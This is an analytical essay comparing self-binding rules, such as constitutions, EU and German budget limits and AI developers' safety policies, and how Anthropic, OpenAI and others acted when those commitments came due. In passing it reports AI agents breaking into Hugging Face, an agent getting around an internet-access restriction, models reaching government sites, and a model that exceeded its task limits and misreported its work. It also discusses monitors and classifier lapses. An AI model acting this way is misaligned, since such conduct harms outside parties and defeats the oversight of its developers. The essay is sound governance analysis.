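The first doubt is whether people write constitutions in calm conditions. Elster (1995) reviewed constitutions from the 1780s to the 1990s and found that almost all were written after a revolution, a war, the collapse of a regime or some other emergency. Sweden's 1974 constitution was a rare exception. In July 1789, French deputies debated while the king moved troops near their assembly, and Franco's army and Basque terrorism influenced the negotiations over Spain's 1978 constitution. Elster called this a paradox, because a text meant to last indefinitely ought to come from calm and impartial argument.

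But people who wait for a calmer time may never agree, because nothing forces them to. Elster gives the examples of Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where attempts at constitutional change failed because nobody urgently needed them. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, also notes that constitutions often emerge from crises. On his theory, this is because people who have just suffered the same abuse find it easier to agree on what to forbid. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the break-in at Hugging Face fits this pattern.

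Elster's other, more damaging correction in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) draws on the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to favour a strong court, because the court will restrain its opponents. Elster adds that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. Similarly, if today's executives write a safety policy that mostly restricts their successors or competitors, they may be sincere without having given up anything themselves.

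People have rarely been calm when writing constitutions, so there is little support for the claim that calm is what makes their rules better. There is still a good case for separating the writers of a rule from its immediate effects. Elster recommends that a specially convened assembly write the constitution, so that legislators don't decide how much power legislators should have. He also suggests that, where a country can wait, the text should take effect only some time after its adoption, which reduces the temptation to write it for short-term advantage. Both measures make it harder for the writers to benefit from the rule, and neither requires them to be calm. Similarly, Babcock's students bargained more reasonably when they had read the file before learning which side they were on.

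This separation is never complete. Mittal and colleagues stress that the delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 knew which states they represented and how each clause might affect them. The delegates still wrote a durable constitution, perhaps because the states had conflicting interests and each could bargain against the others. An AI company's board has no opposing party to bargain with when it writes a safety policy.

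### Governments that limit their own borrowing

Budget rules come closer than constitutions to a body binding itself, because the politicians who make them often have to keep them. A government can please voters now by borrowing and leave later governments to repay much of the debt, so its plans are likely to suffer from the time inconsistency that Strotz described. Many governments have therefore promised to keep their deficits below a fixed number, which is easy to state and which outsiders can check.

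The best-known example is the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which backed up an earlier limit on annual deficits of 3% of GDP. Germany pressed hardest for it because it feared that countries such as Italy would borrow too much once they shared a currency with it. A euro country that stayed above the limit could eventually face a fine of up to 0.5% of GDP. The European Commission examined the figures and made recommendations, but the countries' finance ministers voted on what to do.

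France and Germany both ran deficits above the 3% limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving both a step closer to fines. The ministers needed a two-thirds majority of weighted votes to adopt the recommendations. A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. The recommendations failed, and the ministers put the proceedings on hold over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, but accepted that the ministers did not have to adopt the Commission's recommendations. The next year, governments widened the exceptions in the Pact and allowed longer deadlines. As of 2025, the EU had never fined a country for an excessive deficit.

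The Pact had a clear number, public measurements and a penalty, but it still failed against its two largest members because it relied on a vote by ministers who knew they might be judged next. Several of their governments had deficits to worry about. Germany also turned out to have wanted a rule that would bind other countries, as Seip would have predicted.

Germany bound itself more tightly in 2009, when it wrote a "debt brake" into its constitution. The rule limited the federal government's deficit to 0.35% of GDP, after adjusting for the state of the economy. The limit did not fully apply until 2016, and a stricter ban on borrowing by the sixteen states began only in 2020, so the politicians who voted for the rule left most of the difficult budget decisions to others. Parliament could suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the government's control, but only with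 a majority of all its members and a plan for repayment. Changing the rule itself required a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

Parliament suspended the brake in 2020, 2021 and 2022, because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis. €60 billion of the borrowing permitted for 2021 went unused, and in early 2022 a new governing coalition moved this allowance into a climate fund to spend in later years. Members of parliament from the main opposition group, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, challenged the transfer in the Constitutional Court, which struck it down in November 2023. The court held that emergency borrowing must have a clear connection to the emergency and that the government can't carry unused permission to borrow from one year into another.

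The ruling blocked €60 billion of planned government spending and forced the government to suspend the debt brake for 2023. The governing coalition argued about the budget for the next year until it collapsed. A company that interprets its own safety policy faces no comparable consequences. But the court acted only because a rival party brought the case, which is the kind of check Madison favored.

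The same rival party, the Christian Democrats, then changed the rule. Their leader, Friedrich Merz, campaigned in early 2025 on keeping the debt brake and won the election. In March, as doubts grew about American protection of Europe, his party and the Social Democrats proposed to exempt most defence spending above 1% of GDP and to set up a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate outside the limit. Opponents of the plan would hold more than a third of the seats in the new parliament, enough to block it, so its supporters recalled the old parliament, which passed the amendment by 513 votes to 207. That was 24 votes more than the amendment needed.

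Critics saw this as a trick and supporters saw it as a necessary response to a change in the world, but it was lawful and public. The two-thirds rule could not keep the limit in place once the main parties wanted to change it, but it forced them to defend the change openly and to negotiate with the Greens, whose votes they needed. The earlier transfer to the climate fund would have achieved some of the same things with a simple majority and much less attention.

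### Do the rules reduce borrowing?

The economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter examined 51 national budget rules in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2015 and found that governments complied in about half of the years. A rule can reduce borrowing even when a government breaks it. For example, a government that would have run a deficit of 6% without a rule might run one of 4% under a rule that allows 3%. In earlier work, Reuter found that budgets tended to move towards the limits after governments adopted them, even where governments missed the limits.

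Showing that the rule caused the change is much harder. Five countries with thrifty voters might run deficits of 1%, while five with less thrifty voters run deficits of 4%. If only the thrifty five adopt a rule, a comparison of the two groups will show that countries with rules borrow three percentage points less, even if the rules do nothing. Conversely, if countries adopt strict rules because they are already deep in debt, the rules will look useless or harmful even if they reduce borrowing.

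*Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combines 30 studies of budget rules. Taken at face value, the studies suggest that rules restrain governments. But their results depend partly on whether they allow for the possibility that prudent countries choose rules, and journals appear to have favoured studies that found an effect. Once the paper corrected for these two biases, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for budget rules is therefore weaker than a count of favourable studies would suggest, though a real effect could be too small or too variable for 30 studies to detect.

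Germany's own record has the same ambiguity. Its public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to just under 60% in 2019, and supporters of the debt brake give it some of the credit. But economic growth and very low interest rates may also have contributed, as may the dislike of debt that had already led German voters to accept the brake.

Comparisons of AI developers with and without safety policies have this problem too. If Anthropic takes more precautions than a developer that has published nothing, the policy may be the cause, or its founders' existing worries may have led to both the policy and the precautions. It is more informative to compare what a company wanted to do at a particular moment with what its policy required. We can tell whether the policy made a difference only if the two differ.

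## What did AI companies do when their commitments came due?

In early 2025, AI developers began to face situations where keeping a promise would require a sacrifice. Outsiders rarely know what a company would have done without the promise, so they have to infer it from the timing, what staff later reveal and how the company behaves when no rule applies. The table lists the main cases up to November 2026. In the last two, no published rule seems to have required the company to hold back.

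| Company | Commitment | What tested it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Publish a safety policy by February 2025 | The Paris AI summit | Published one a week before the summit |
| xAI | Publish a revised policy by May 2025 | Its own deadline | Published it in August, after releasing Grok 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Report on the safety of important new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Published a first report about three weeks after release |
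| Anthropic | Use ASL-3 safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the weapons threshold | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Switched them on, eight days after narrowing the security standard |
| OpenAI | Have safeguards before release at the High level | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Treated it as High and released it with extra safeguards |
| OpenAI | Have safeguards during development at the Critical level | Astra, August 2026 | Paused some work, then released a restricted version |
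| Anthropic | Have much stronger security by the time AI doubles the pace of its research | Its own figures, autumn 2026 | Stated that it had crossed the line and was evaluating the implications |
| OpenAI | None published | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Withheld it |
| Anthropic | None published | Its next model, autumn 2026 | Delayed training by at least six weeks |

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards

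On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer show that the model was below the weapons threshold.

The new measures included classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers for dangerous content. They also included limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice.

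Eight days before the release, Anthropic had published version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders". These are employees who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees fit that description.

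Karnofsky's later account suggests that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled colleague with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. The amendment may therefore have resolved a real confusion, but it did so by choosing the easier interpretation a week before the standard applied. Anthropic did at least publish the change first, as CONSORT asks of researchers who change an outcome. It met the amended commitment, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the original.

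Karnofsky provides the best evidence that a policy changed what a company did. His example is protection against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get an answer the model should refuse. Researchers developed Anthropic's classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to solve this problem, and then much of the rest of the company had to help. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure partner companies selling the models used the same protections.

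Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky expects that without the policy, only some teams would have made an effort and the protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether the result justified all the work.

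Karnofsky is more doubtful about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity and concentrate on preventing the theft of weights, but he worries that it also led the company to neglect duller improvements that would have protected against many kinds of attack. Karnofsky has a stake in defending these policies, but he was also arguing for a looser one and pointed out several faults in the old version unprompted.

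The classifiers also had a gap that Anthropic did not know about. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the biological weapons classifiers did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and judge their answers. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off the classifiers and the logs that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations on these platforms.

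Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them, more than half from Anthropic's own teams. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reports that the company found no clearly worrying use that would have significantly helped anyone develop a weapon, but raised its assessment of the risk. The practical harm was probably small, since Anthropic had vetted the contractors. But the lapse began in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards, so for eleven months anyone checking whether Anthropic had kept its promise would have concluded that it had, which was partly wrong. Anthropic concluded that other problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

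### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced many of the old requirements with reports on risk, due every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts these reports among the few parts of the policy that matter as commitments and considers the rest a plan that the company can change at any time. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic had revised two thresholds, one for models that help develop new biological and chemical weapons and one for models that automate AI research.

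According to the Russian report, the old weapons threshold covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only models that can functionally replace scarce human expertise. Suppose a model halves the time a trained virologist needs to modify a virus. It would meet the old threshold but not the new one, because attackers would still have to recruit the virologist.

There is a case for the new wording, since skilled people are probably what most would-be attackers lack, and "significantly" had always been hard to judge. But the new threshold is harder to reach, and a trained virologist with a powerful assistant may be the most dangerous user. The timing is also a problem. The report assesses models that Anthropic already had by 15 July, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold before or after getting the models' test results.

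The threshold for AI research came due within three months. In version 2.2, the lower of two such thresholds had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By the autumn of 2026, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold was the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) By then, Anthropic planned to have security that could stop the best-resourced hackers and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

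Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. It then gave METR eleven weeks to examine the claim, with access to unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff. Rodriguez writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's published estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The philosopher Toby Ord thought the true figure might be closer to 1.4, because one of the models came from an unusually large training run.

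METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If progress is running at 1.97 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.97, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times. A company in this position has almost reached the threshold if it counts the whole speed-up, but it can say it is below the threshold if it counts only AI's contribution.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company was already past it, based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was below a threshold, and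 an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 could not have shown that.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then stated, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had crossed the line, based on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. The condition in its commitment had therefore been met before the company had announced what it would do in response. It had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

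The dispute might never have become public without outside review, which Anthropic had promised to work towards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing from it. In the research study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can see that METR disagreed with Anthropic, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

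### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI first applied its framework's High rule to a biological danger in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High even though it had no definite evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. The Critical rule, which also covers development, went unused for another year.

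When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights among these controls. Monitors would read the model's reasoning and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra's hacking abilities before release.

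Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that many other projects involving Astra or cybersecurity remained stopped until they could meet the tougher standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed until then, however long it took. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

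OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI can fairly claim to have followed its framework, and it stopped work before it was sure that the rule applied. But the rule gave limited protection because OpenAI introduced the stricter controls partway through Astra's development, so part of the work went ahead without them. This will tend to happen whenever a rule about development depends on testing a model that already exists. A developer could avoid it only by predicting before training that the model might become Critical, and protecting the whole process from the start.

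The other limit is that OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were enough. The framework did not specify any for the Critical level, so staff worked them out while a valuable product remained unreleased. The release came 27 days after the first warning. Nothing in the framework required a longer wait, and the safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI had no earlier standard to compare them with. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that these companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards they had not adopted themselves.

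The organisation applying the framework was also changing. The *Financial Times* reported that in late July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most extreme risks. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of the story, adds that other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. If the *Financial Times* was right, OpenAI disbanded the only group whose own position depended on the framework just before the framework faced its hardest test.

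OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten framework by the end of November 2026, and it judged Astra under the old one. On 18 November it described how it now protects models at each stage from research to release, but that description does not replace the old thresholds. For at least three months, the company therefore worked partly by standards that outsiders could not compare with a published rule.

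### Late and missing documents

Some commitments required a company only to publish something, which is far easier than pausing a model, but companies missed several of these as well. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety policies before the Paris summit of February 2025, and Meta published its policy a week before the summit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, produced a draft that covered only unspecified future models and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July without a safety report, and published both the report and the revised policy in August.

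Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, then published a short report about three weeks later and added more detail after that. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. People had been using the model for those three weeks without the report, and a safety report is most useful before release, while someone can still object.

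In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They broke the eight White House commitments into specific actions and checked what each of sixteen companies had publicly disclosed about them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

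A company that guards its weights well but never discusses its methods would also get zero, so these scores measure openness better than they measure security. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but if a signatory discloses nothing, the public can't tell whether it kept its promise.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies in July 2025. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI each received a D. The institute found that only the top three reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism. Meta's policy depends on such tests, so readers of its reports could not have checked whether it was applying its own thresholds.

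By METR's tally, 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a policy by December 2025. They had also agreed to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Only 30% had published thresholds together with conditions for halting both development and release.

OpenAI came first in one of these audits and second in the other, but a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Neither audit was designed to check which monitors ran during such tests, and OpenAI had not realised how much that mattered.

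### Holding back without a published rule

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had fallen slightly short on staying within the limits of its task and on telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to get past it in a way nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models.

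The 2025 framework sets thresholds for abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had listed some kinds of misconduct, such as undermining safeguards, as research subjects but set no thresholds for them. So no threshold clearly required OpenAI to withhold the model. One could argue that the Critical rule did so indirectly, since a model that is skilled at hacking and exceeds its instructions is hard to make safe. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold it, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work.

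By then OpenAI had also stopped much of its other work. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

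Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve its work on alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

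Six weeks is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up almost half its lead. But only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. Large projects often run late, and an outsider can't tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one that the company later describes as caution.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If all three advanced the frontier, a new one arrived every five or six weeks, and a 14-day wait would have kept the newest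 model out of this research about a third of the time. Researchers could still have used the previous model, so progress would have slowed by much less than a third.

Both steps went beyond what Anthropic had recently led investors to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October listing documents as meaning that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace its development only together with the rest of the industry. The documents also presented AI that improves AI as central to the business, and warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. These promises to investors gave Anthropic some reason not to slow that process, but it still slowed it, if only by two weeks per model.

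### What made the companies act?

The break-in at Hugging Face came only a few weeks before the first pause on Astra, so it is hard to tell whether the framework or the incident led to the pause. The framework attaches duties to a model's abilities, so if it was the main cause, we would expect OpenAI to restrict Astra in particular. If the main cause was the break-in, we would expect tighter control of agents in general, including models the framework did not restrict. OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August and had begun tightening its control of agents in general by 18 August. It cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

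The framework probably explains why OpenAI singled out Astra, and the incident probably explains why it changed so much else so quickly. But OpenAI had known since April 2025 that a Critical model would need safeguards during development, and it extended its monitoring to cover development only after its agents had attacked another company. So the written rule did not make OpenAI do much of this preparation in advance.

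Karnofsky noticed something similar at Anthropic. Staff worked urgently towards ASL-3, which was close and fairly well defined, but lost that urgency when they faced the abstract and daunting goals of ASL-4. It seemed the company could either try long shots, which would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. A policy seems to be best at driving work when the people doing it know what they have to build and believe they can finish it in time. Those conditions do not hold for the most dangerous models, because nobody yet knows what to build for them.

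Employees and job candidates can also put pressure on companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even so, if rivals believe them, a practice could spread between companies without a rule requiring it.

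Public pressure was intense when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. That month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days before the decision, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies. Astra's behaviour was sufficient reason to withhold it, but a company under less scrutiny might have released a model that, in Jain's words, "didn't quite meet the bar".

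The causes of Anthropic's delay are even harder to separate. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down in September, and would have looked insincere if his own company had continued at full speed. But the delay also served the purpose of the old policy, which would have required Anthropic to secure a sufficiently dangerous model's weights before training another like it. People who had spent years preparing for that rule may have kept thinking in its terms after Anthropic dropped it. The 14-day waiting period will be easier to check, because for each new model Anthropic would only have to publish the date it finished training and the date its researchers first used the model to improve the next one.

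## When should a company loosen a safety commitment it has made?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise that might have required it to delay its next model that November. No other rule required a delay. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, defended it at length, and people who had relied on the promise answered him. Between them they made most of the arguments for and against loosening a safety commitment.

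### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models got ahead of its safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz). Williams and Freund report that competitors' actions could justify an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

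The second version, from October 2024, had the broader footnote, which also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if an ordinary rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. It could not use the footnote for a threshold that it reached well ahead of everyone else.

METR also described an escape clause when it introduced these policies to the public in 2023. In METR's version, a developer could carry on if others' work had become unacceptably dangerous and the developer had tried everything else. METR meant the clause to raise an alarm, so the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

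OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition stops two companies from repeatedly using each other as an excuse to cut safeguards, because neither may drop below the other. It gives less protection when a third company has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then cut its own deeply and still meet the condition, and only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent that.

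Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, lists the measures Anthropic promises to take separately from those it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up research, every developer protect its model weights to roughly the second highest of RAND's five security levels. Its own promises include ambitious security research and complete records of its AI development, but not that level of protection.

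Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public but not binding, and regular Risk Reports. In these reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because others are already creating the same danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In that one respect, the new policy is stricter than version 2.2, which didn't require either body's approval before a release.

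An appendix contains what remains of the promise to pause. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else with an extremely capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it still believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their protection and delay if it has to. In April, after readers asked, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in other cases. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

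In its official explanation, Anthropic said it had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher thresholds, and would then share the work of protecting against it. Instead, it found that its tests gave ambiguous results, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It could have kept the old structure by defining those requirements so loosely that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

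### Does one company's pause make the world safer?

Karnofsky first argues that a careful company may make no one safer by pausing development. If others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. He also thought that in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and would help its rivals raise money and hire staff. A company in the lead is better placed to propose that all developers slow down.

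Some invented figures show what this argument depends on. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one company stops and the others don't change, the figure falls to about 7.8%. But if the other four become slightly more reckless without a careful competitor to measure up to, and the chance for each rises by half a percentage point to 2.5%, the total is 9.6% again. If the pause instead frightens the others into taking more care, the total falls below 7.8%. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic and its critics mostly disagree about whether a pause would make the other companies more careful or less.

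The same figures show why critics distrust the argument. Each of the five companies can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points. But if they all continue for that reason, the public still faces the full 9.6% risk. Mowshowitz expects rivals' behaviour to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead.

Williams and Freund accept that a company acting alone faces a real problem, but they think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing much harder for regulation. Mowshowitz similarly complained that Anthropic's leaders blamed a lack of political will but had rarely explained the situation plainly or called for what they said was missing. This criticism has since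 lost some force, because Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, asked in November for mandatory testing and measures against AI systems that improve themselves.

### Three kinds of rival

The earlier example of two companies showed that a promise to pause can stop a rival that fears being left behind but can backfire against one that wants to win. The tables below add a third kind of rival. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to a cautious company, and the second is its value to the rival. The cautious company's numbers are the same in every table. It likes a joint pause best and pausing alone least.

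A rival that is mainly worried about the danger also likes a joint pause best:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Company continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the cautious company pauses unconditionally, this rival gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so it pauses too. The old version of Anthropic's policy made the most sense against a rival like this.

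A rival that is tempted to win would rather pause together than race, but would most like to continue alone:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the cautious company pauses unconditionally, it now gets 1, less than it would get in a race. A promise to pause only if the rival does works, because the rival must then choose between a joint pause worth 3 and a race worth 2.

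Finally, a rival may prefer the race to a joint pause, perhaps because it is behind and wants to catch up or because it thinks the danger is exaggerated:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Company continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

Neither kind of promise changes what this rival does. It continues if the cautious company pauses, and it chooses a race over a joint pause. Only something from outside can stop it, such as a law or evidence that convinces it of the danger.

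Karnofsky wrote that some of Anthropic's rivals, not far behind the leaders, would see another company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", but he declined to name them. If he is right, neither Anthropic's old promise nor a conditional one could have worked on those companies. His claim is plausible, but readers can't check it without knowing which companies he means. OpenAI's long halts in the autumn of 2026 suggest that at least one leading developer doesn't always put speed first, though it stopped because of its own incidents, not because a rival had paused.

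A company rarely knows which kind of rival it has. With these payoffs, pausing unconditionally is worth 4 if the rival is worried and 1 if it isn't, and continuing is worth 2. If *a* is the chance that the rival is worried, pausing is the better choice when

4*a* + 1(1 − *a*) > 2

or when *a* is more than one third. The odds get worse with more competitors if a single one that continues is enough to spoil the pause. With three rivals that are each 70% likely to be worried, the chance that all of them are is 34%, just enough to justify pausing. With four, it is 24%.

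In the tables, a conditional promise is never worse than an unconditional one. It gets the same result against a worried rival and limits the loss against a determined one. In practice, though, the company has to know what its rival is doing. Karnofsky emphasises how little companies know about one another's safeguards, especially for models that are still in training or used only by staff. He doubts that the promises in Anthropic's appendix do much to solve the coordination problem.

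Anthropic promises to match its competitors only once it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for their models' safety. A single competitor that didn't meet this condition would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could also wait for the others to go first, and they might all keep racing even though they would all prefer to stop. A conditional promise would be more useful if it included a first step, such as a short pause on a stated date that the company extends only if its rivals join in.

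### When crossing a threshold costs too much to admit

Karnofsky's second argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, as he understood it, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down drastically, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it before it did.

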